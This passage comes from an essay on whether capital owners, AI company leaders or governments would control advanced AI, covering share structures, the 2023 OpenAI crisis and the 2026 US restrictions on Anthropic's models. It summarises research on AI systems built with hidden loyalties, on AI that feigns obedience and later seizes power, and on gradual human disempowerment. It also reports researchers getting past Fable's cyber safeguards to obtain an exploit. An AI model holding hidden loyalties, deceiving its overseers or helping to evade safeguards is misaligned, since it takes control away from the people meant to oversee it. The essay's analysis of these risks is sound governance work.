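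AI could remove most of these obstacles, because anyone with enough chips can copy a brilliant AI engineer thousands of times. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes a more everyday version of this change. Organisations rely heavily on unwritten local knowledge, such as a foreman's feel for an unreliable machine. Nobody can own that knowledge separately from the foreman, which gives the foreman some power. Once an AI system can record it, someone else can own it. AI also lets one decision-maker take in far more information, so there is less reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot.

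Today a billionaire who wants to found a newspaper, influence an election or design a weapon has to find people who are both able and willing to do the work. If AI labour really is for sale, AI workers could remove that check on private wealth, much as AI soldiers could remove a check on rulers. This is probably the best part of the case that owners of capital would control advanced AI.

But the owners of capital can buy access to advanced AI only if someone will sell it. A developer may keep its best model for its own use, and a government may decide who can have it. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied regardless of how much a customer was willing to pay. If the strongest systems stay off the market, a rich outsider can buy a very good AI workforce and still be weaker than someone with exclusive access to a better one. The argument so far depends on the unstated assumption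 that AI labour will be an ordinary commodity, like electricity. Competition of the kind Goldstein and Salib describe would make that more likely, though always with a delay.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine ask what happens to everyone who has no capital. They compare AI with oil. In a rentier state, the government lives mainly on income from a natural resource, so it has little financial reason to educate its people or help them prosper. Drago and Laine predict that powerful organisations that can rely on AI will likewise lose their incentive to invest in people, which they call the intelligence curse.

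This would affect even jobs that no machine could take. Parents may always want human teachers for their children, but governments would have less reason to fund schools, and families without wages could not pay the teachers themselves.

The curse would show up in government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other governments start to depend on AI companies for revenue the way these two depend on oil.

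But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle took the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute autocrats' generosity to fear of revolt.

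Norway did better than either. It already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil, and its state fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. So a country's institutions when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. Drago and Laine doubt that a government's fear of revolt will protect anyone once it has AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

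The comparison with oil supports Drago and Laine's worry about ordinary people, but it counts against the claim that private owners will rule. In Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway, oil rents go through the state, so whoever governs the country decides who gets rich from them. Drago and Laine expect AI to be different, at least at first, because private companies are building it. They think the developers will become the new rentiers and that states will depend on taxing them. Whether that arrangement would last depends on which side could do without the other.

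### Owners who do not decide

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owners might keep their wealth and still lose control of the economy to the AI systems that run it. He was responding to people who expect humanity to live comfortably off the profits of AI labour and stay in charge because it owns everything. Millidge thinks this outcome is possible but would not happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

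He compares humanity in this scenario to a landed aristocracy, in a passage that *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes. Small landowning classes dominated almost all societies before the Industrial Revolution, so people who live on rents can keep power for a long time. But many aristocrats also led armies and sat as judges, which made them useful. A shareholder whose AI systems do everything would be a purer rentier than a medieval lord.

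Kulveit and colleagues describe how owners of capital might be sidelined without a revolt. Today's economy mostly serves people because people do the work and buy the products. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for around 70%. As AI systems get better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on human approval will be slower and lose business. Owners would then have to hand decisions over to AI to stay rich.

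Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps on dividends or a state income, while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. People who still own shares could be among those affected in either outcome.

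Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners who notice they are losing control and change course will lose out to competitors who don't. This argument conflates two ways of losing control. In one, the AI systems have aims of their own, and the owner's instructions no longer determine what happens. In the other, the systems obey perfectly, but an owner who spends money on anything except growth falls behind. In this second case the owner can still give any order, though most orders would be expensive.

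Trammell and Patel show how strong the pressure to save rather than spend could be. On their account, the people who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk will end up owning nearly everything. If capital doubled every year, a dollar spent on a political campaign today would leave its owner more than a thousand dollars poorer ten years later. This competition favours people who rarely spend their money, even on gaining political power. The pressure would ease if growth slowed, or if an owner cared more about achieving a particular goal than about staying among the richest.

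Wealthy families may also limit their own control over their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect more people to leave fortunes in trusts that stop their heirs from spending quickly. The heirs would have a right to income, but the terms of the trust and the AI systems managing it would determine most other things.

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that people would own and AI systems would run, separating ownership from control in a similar way. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then sign contracts and delegate tasks to other AI systems. The main purpose is to let courts trace an AI system's actions to someone they can hold responsible. But Arbel and colleagues expect the company's goals to come to match those of its senior AI managers. In response to worries about inequality, they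 point out that governments could tax A-corps, and that otherwise the returns from automation may well go to a few AI companies.

These arguments depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the opposite worry in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel. Their argument about which humans will be rich assumes that humans keep control. Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but asks why humans would still own the capital, or control anything, in a world where AI systems multiply without limit and do all the work.

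### Who would enforce ownership?

Even if AI systems obey people, and the systems' owners want to use the power this gives them, ownership depends on others honouring it. Courts decide who owns a data centre and police remove intruders, and without them whoever could hold the data centre would control it.

States have had practical reasons to protect rich people's property, because they have needed investors to pay for new factories and capable people to run them. A government that seizes one factory may find that nobody builds another. If factories could reproduce themselves, a government could seize them once and never need an investor again. The intelligence curse would then apply to the rich as well, since shareholders in a fully automated company contribute no more to production than unemployed workers do. Rulers have seized tycoons' property before, even when they needed tycoons more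 than they would in this case.

Competition between countries for capital may be owners' best protection. Owners can't easily move most equipment, but they can make their next investment in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor then invests only in the other country, the holdings there become twice as large in about a decade at a 5% return, or in a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, so governments would have good reason to treat investors well.

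The threat to leave works best against a government that plans to be around for a long time and still worries about rivals. It would be less useful against a government that had already decided to seize the data centres, or after one country had pulled far ahead. Trammell and Patel also suggest that owners might put machines in international waters or in space, where no country could tax them. No country's police would protect the machines there. An owner could buy an AI security force to guard them, but would then have a private army and no longer be relying on wealth alone.

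Voters might redistribute the capital peacefully. Trammell and Patel think this should become easier if democracy survives, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They favour a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot escape it. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), treats the case for such a tax as a separate issue from whether labour's share will fall to zero, since it also depends on who would ultimately pay the tax and whether countries would cooperate. The tax would require a state that could make owners pay, and owners with enough influence to block it would still need that state to recognise their property.

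It is unclear why democracy would survive if governments no longer needed workers or soldiers. Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that societies could find ways to keep some of that power widely spread, much as people go to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. Nobody has yet described how societies would do this. If ordinary people did have that kind of power, it would limit the owners of capital as well as governments.

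AI systems may eventually do much of the work of enforcing property rights. In a debate about the online post *On Owning Galaxies*, one commenter accepts that these rights might not survive superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) but argues that they could. AI systems might keep following their developers' written specifications in the spirit the developers intended. A specification that required them to respect existing law would protect shareholders along with everyone else. But if AI systems guard the data centres and carry out court orders, owners' rights will depend on what developers, or officials with power over those developers, have trained the systems to respect.

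## Would company leaders control advanced AI?

The executives of a few companies currently decide which rules AI systems will follow. They direct the training, choose who may use the models, and can use them before anyone else. They therefore hold most of the control rights over frontier models, even if their share of the profits is small. They may not keep those rights, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, engineers can resign, and investors can stop paying for data centres.

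### How a founder can own a tenth and control the whole

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of large American companies had mostly stopped controlling them. By control they meant the power to choose the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. The biggest companies had so many small shareholders that none had enough votes to choose a director. Managers proposed the directors, and most shareholders signed the form approving them. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest non-financial companies.

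Technology founders often get the same result on purpose, by selling the public shares with one vote each and keeping shares with ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns ten of them at ten votes each. The founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so a tenth of the company carries about 53% of the votes. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction s of the shares, at m votes each, has this fraction of the votes:

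V = ms / (ms + 1 − s)

A shareholder's fraction of the votes, V, passes one half once their fraction of the company, s, is greater than 1/(m + 1), where each of their shares carries m votes and every other share carries one. With ten votes a share, slightly more than 9% of the company is enough for a majority. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned between 13% and 14% of Meta and had about 61% of the votes, as the formula predicts.

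Such arrangements used to be unusual. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with more than one class have also outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This doesn't show that founder control helps a company, because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on it.

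Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has gone further than issuing shares with ten votes each. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator two days before trading began, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any money. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon and Google are among the partners whose shares have no votes.

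By his figures, each of the seven co-founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10% of the company, and each has promised to give away 80% of their holding. With ordinary ten-vote shares, which usually lose their extra votes when the owner parts with them, this would cut the founders' votes from about 53% to 17%. The special Class F share still gives them 50.1%. Because their control no longer depends on their wealth, they are a very pure example of a corporate elite.

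No single founder of Anthropic has the voting control that Zuckerberg has at Meta, because a majority of the seven must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's board, so a majority of shareholder votes does not bring a majority of directors. The trust has five trustees, and Anthropic set it up to be free of any financial interest in the company. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Sharma (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the trust's seats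 needs further approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own.

OpenAI has a simpler chain of command. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Control of the other three companies depends on founders' votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, though neither is its chief executive. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk has most of the votes there.

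| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, or the foundation by replacing that board |
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | The board, if the trust's directors agree |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, when they vote together | The board, with Page and Brin able to replace it |
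| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board in law, but Zuckerberg could replace the board |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk |

Alphabet is the only one of the five companies where the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, clearly answers to owners who can outvote him. At Meta and xAI, each chief executive also controls the shareholder vote, so others have little power to dismiss him.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to put people above the chief executive, and both arrangements depend on who those people are. Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business they supervise. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that such directors may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends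 the company's board without a vote. Anthropic's founders helped to choose its first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, another law professor, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The power of Anthropic's trustees is also limited. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required size would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described this as a kill switch held by investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the founders could by then overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees have a separate class of shares for such purposes, which vote only on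 a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees choose most of the directors, who supervise the executives, but the executives who founded the company can overrule the trustees with the employees' support.

Outside investors have lost power. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). They now have no seat of their own. An outside shareholder can sue to enforce the trust's rules only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep that share throughout the lawsuit.

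### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

No AI company's formal rules have had a harder test than OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary's investors could not vote for the nonprofit's directors, even though Microsoft alone had committed about $13 billion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no special shares. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

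OpenAI's directors had the right to fire Sam Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, also signed the letter.

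Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened.

OpenAI's board could not direct the company, though it could probably have stopped it. If the directors had held out, they would have kept the company's name and its models but might have lost nearly everyone who knew how to run and improve the models.

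Altman regained his job because the staff and the largest investor preferred him. He would probably have stayed out if 700 people had signed a letter supporting the directors. The crisis is therefore better evidence that a leader needs the cooperation of skilled people than that chief executives can defeat boards, and advanced AI might remove that need. If the same dispute broke out at a company where AI systems did most of the engineering, there might be no mass threat to resign. The outcome might instead depend on whether the systems followed the dismissed executive or the board during those four days. Somebody would have had to settle that in advance, and the executive who oversees the systems' training is well placed to do so.

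### Who decides on a release

Boards rarely dismiss anyone, and much of the power over AI lies in smaller decisions, such as whether a new model is ready for customers. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or another designated person decides. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's standards. OpenAI agreed to this with California's attorney general in October 2025.

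Anthropic leaves the judgement to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. It needs approval from both the board and the trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers are creating anyway, according to Sharma. Anthropic's filing also excludes the trustees from daily management and from setting strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board over a dangerous release.

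Sharma worries that these powers will fail when using them costs money. For example, the safety team might want another three months when customers already have a delivery date and the company has reserved the chips. Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves any launch, so that the company doesn't discover too late that it can't afford to pause. He also wants a written record of anyone who overrides a pause.

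These proposals are sensible, but they deal mainly with the release of models. If a committee blocks a release, executives and their staff may still be able to use the model inside the company. A strong power to block releases could therefore increase insiders' advantage over everyone else, unless the committee also supervises internal use.

### Models the public can't use

Every developer has exclusive access to its newest model for a while, because it has to train and test the model before selling it. The power this brings depends on how long the period lasts and how much better the new model is than the models others can use.

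Developers sometimes extend that period on purpose. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Mythos Preview's developer withheld it from general release because it was too dangerous, but about five months later a freely available Chinese model could build cyberattack tools about as well. Outsiders can't easily tell how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones now, because they can test only the models that companies let them use.

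Companies can also release a model selectively. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic decides who qualifies, and a rejected applicant can't get access by paying more.

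This split probably gives insiders less of an advantage than an unreleased model would. An ordinary customer wanting help with a legal argument or a business plan gets the same model as a Mythos user, because the extra safeguards cover only certain subjects. But cyber skills matter a good deal for power, and the approved group doesn't obviously include the bodies that might need to check a company, such as courts, newspapers or a parliamentary committee.

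### From exclusive access to political power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest argument that exclusive access to advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a country. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons research and cyberattack. A leader with sole access to such systems could get advice and labour that nobody else could match.

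Forethought estimates that if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, one company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, and the company would also have to divert chips from paying customers. But even a thousandth of the lower figure is five million workers, more than three times as many as Amazon employs.

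Exclusive access would make AI with hidden loyalties more dangerous. Such loyalties are hard to find even when an inspector's tools are as good as the developer's, and a company with a large lead would have better tools than any inspector. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that such a company might also become almost the only supplier of AI to governments. Ministries and armed forces could then end up using systems loyal to the company's chief executive, and each generation of systems could pass that loyalty on to the next.

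In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reject them, saying they would slow the work down. The company then has a workforce that will do things its old engineers would have refused. Years later, somebody may ask the AI to build loyalties into the next system. A company could make each of these choices for ordinary commercial reasons, which makes this scenario more convincing than one that begins with a conspiracy.

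Hadshar also describes how a few companies with vast AI workforces could gain power without a coup. They would shape public opinion, strike deals with politicians and influence which candidates the parties put forward. Elections would continue and living standards might rise, but a small group would decide the most important questions, including who gets access to AI. She expects such gradual change to combine with more abrupt seizures of power.

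The argument for an abrupt seizure of power depends on AI that is both far ahead of everyone else's and obedient. Forethought says the systems of 2025 were nowhere near capable enough, and Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Forethought also suggests that a leader might be able to take power using AI that only appeared obedient, and hold it until the AI took power for itself.

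### Sharing access, and the risk of misuse

Forethought's main remedy for exclusive access is to give several independent institutions the same capabilities. If a legislature, an auditor and rival companies all had systems as good as the chief executive's, they could look for hidden loyalties, recognise a dangerous plan, and tell the public what they found with enough technical skill to be believed.

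Companies limit access because more users mean more chances of misuse. Before each release, Anthropic tests whether the model could help cyberattackers, and depending on the results it may delay the model, restrict it or keep it from general use. The concern is serious because a single criminal with a very capable model can do harm that many responsible users can't undo.

But the two sides of this dispute are often talking about different groups of people. Forethought proposes sharing with chosen institutions, while the misuse argument is strongest against giving a model to everyone. A dozen vetted institutions would add few criminals to the list of users, but they would give thieves more targets. If each holder of the weights had a 2% chance of losing them to theft in a given year, the risk of at least one theft would be 2% with one company and about 18% with ten holders. The 2% is invented,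 and the calculation assumes that one theft doesn't change the chance of another. On that assumption, every new holder who could be robbed raises the combined risk, though good protection makes the increase smaller.

Institutions could avoid most of that by using the model on the developer's own computers. But the developer could then monitor their requests or cut off their access, possibly just when they needed the model to investigate the developer. A compromise would be to put the model in a secure data centre that neither side could shut down alone, though whoever guarded the building would gain some power.

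Institutions with the same model would still have far fewer chips to run it on than the company. Forethought recommends that developers also disclose how they are using their computing power, which may matter as much as sharing the model. If disclosure showed that a tenth of a company's chips had gone to a project no one could explain, people would have a reason to ask questions.

On balance, the misuse argument justifies keeping dangerous capabilities from the general public, but not leaving them to the company's leaders alone. Selective release already gives some trusted outsiders more access than the public. Anthropic could extend that access to people whose job is to check power, although it would be better if someone else chose them.

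### What could restrain a company's leaders

Several groups can stop company leaders. Rivals can catch up, staff can leave, investors can refuse money, and governments can use force. Each of these checks has already restrained AI companies, but some would remain more effective than others if AI became much more capable.

Rivals constrain a company's leader most when their models are nearly as good as the company's own. Public models from different developers are still only months apart, so a leader who tried to exploit a private lead today would not have long to do it. Hadshar expects larger gaps even without an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Rivals also can't see what happens inside each other's companies, and a chief executive doesn't lose customers by making an AI workforce personally loyal.

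Staff defeated a board in 2023 and could in principle defeat a chief executive. They are probably the strongest restraint on company leaders at the moment, since they know what the company is doing and can tell others. Automating AI research threatens this restraint more directly than any other, because fewer people will see wrongdoing they could report once AI systems write the code and run the experiments. Hadshar points out that there may be no arrangement for AI systems to report wrongdoing in place of staff.

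Shareholders can do little with their votes. Anthropic warns buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", in a passage Lichtenberg quotes. The company's need for money restrains its leaders more. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The rest has to come largely from customers or further investors and lenders, so Anthropic's leaders can't ignore the market for long, however many votes they have. This need would restrain them much less if AI systems could earn the money without a large sales force or the goodwill of partners.

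More generally, all these groups might fail to act in time. When 80,000 Hours suggested to Hadshar that people should be able to coordinate against extreme concentration of power because hardly anyone wants it, she replied that they first have to understand what is happening. Very fast technical change could make that difficult, and powerful people could deliberately add to the confusion. The OpenAI crisis at least took place in public, with a named executive and a clear event to oppose. Staff and investors would have nothing so obvious to react to if an AI system were gradually changed to put different people's instructions first.

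Forethought accepts that a determined leader could dismantle many safeguards, but argues that most leaders will plan to do so only if they see an opportunity. Executives also have a selfish reason to agree to limits early, while none of them knows who will end up in the lead. An executive with a large private lead has much less reason to agree. By then, a government may be the only body that can restrain the company without its consent, as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models showed.

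## Would governments control the companies that build advanced AI?

Governments can fine or imprison the people who run AI companies in their countries, and can shut down the companies' data centres. Whether this amounts to control depends on what a government gets by using these powers. Some bring in money, and others let the state stop a company from releasing or selling a model. Officials find it harder to secure the use of a model on their own terms, or to make its developer train it differently.

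### What each power gives the state

| Power | What the government does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Forbids a company to supply foreigners without a licence | A veto over foreign customers, and sometimes in practice over everyone |
| Licensing | Requires approval before a company releases a model | A veto over each release, usually with a chance to test the model first |
| Procurement ban | Stops buying from a company and tells contractors to stop too | Neither money nor use, only a threat to companies that want its business |
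| Equity stake | Buys or demands shares | Money, plus a veto if the shares carry special rights |
| Prosecution | Charges a company or its leaders with crimes | Fines, and obedience from others who fear the same |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership | Money, a veto and use, if enough staff stay to run the models |

Governments sometimes accept money in return for permission they could refuse. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Government shareholdings also bring different degrees of control. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel that month, but no seat on its board. When a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government demanded a single "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president block a plant closure or a move abroad.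 An official who wanted to control an AI developer would prefer the golden share, which separates control from money, like the special share that Anthropic's founders hold.

Nationalisation seems to be the most complete form of control. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) imagined the US government and a few allies, fearing catastrophe, monopolising computing power, data centres, algorithms and talent, much as in the Manhattan Project. But they thought the government understood AI less well than the companies did, partly because it could not pay competitive salaries. This lack of expertise would also make a nationalised developer hard to run. Expertise would matter less if AI systems did most of the research, so nationalisation might become easier just as the models became more valuable.

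An American president would also need Congress's approval to take control of AI companies. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it.

### The executive order of June 2026

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from general release, officials began to discuss vetting new models. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested treating them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. On 21 May, President Trump rejected a draft executive order a few hours before he was due to sign it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, links his decision to reported objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

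Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it.
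3. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the courts would have stopped the president from imposing one without a statute.

This favored the companies, because they avoided a mandatory review and the government got only voluntary access. But 30 days of early access could be very valuable to a spy agency. Leicht pointed out in *Cut Off*, an essay from before the June restrictions, that the NSA keeps a stock of undisclosed software flaws for its own operations. The agency would want to know which of these flaws a new model can find, so that it can use them before everyone else installs the patch.

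### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos went only to a small group for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed an export limit, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the government had given no details of its concern. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

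The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. The law professor Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

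Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the danger of this trick can hardly explain the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations in circulation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without asking the White House, and that the administration was continuing an older quarrel with Anthropic over military uses. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's handling of the vulnerabilities.

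The legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule or comment period. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had applied export controls to the use of an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology to that person. That condition is hard to apply to Fable, because users get answers to their questions but never see the weights.

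The Commerce Department might reply that a foreign developer could copy the model's skills through distillation, by training another model on enough of its answers. But it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly than the sharing of object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The same regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

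None of this helped Anthropic much at the time. Another company sued on 23 June, while Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's latest valuation had topped $900 billion and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic still had to send a co-founder, Tom Brown, to talk to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role.

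The Commerce Department restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

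The state had more power than Anthropic in this case. One letter was enough to stop one of the world's most capable models, and Anthropic accepted lasting obligations to get it back. But the government needed Anthropic's engineers to repair the model, and its own order had locked some of them out. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes emergency export controls and private pressure as blunt tools.

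### GPT-5.6 and the unwritten licence

Officials asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and it complied without a formal order. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

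The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this was licensing in all but name. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway, but the request carried more weight because the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market. Officials reportedly finished the "voluntary" framework in August without publishing it. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

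An unwritten licence in some ways gives a government more power over a company than a written one. A company that loses its licence under a statute can usually ask a court whether officials followed the statute. OpenAI had only accepted a request, so it had no such statute to invoke. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can keep extracting concessions. The first may be sensible security measures, and later ones may concern what the model is allowed to say.

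The episode also counts against the idea that company leaders had bought the government. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken by the change.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun months earlier. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

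Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also keeps contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, so it does much more than end one contract. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Anthropic said the government could simply have stopped buying the model.

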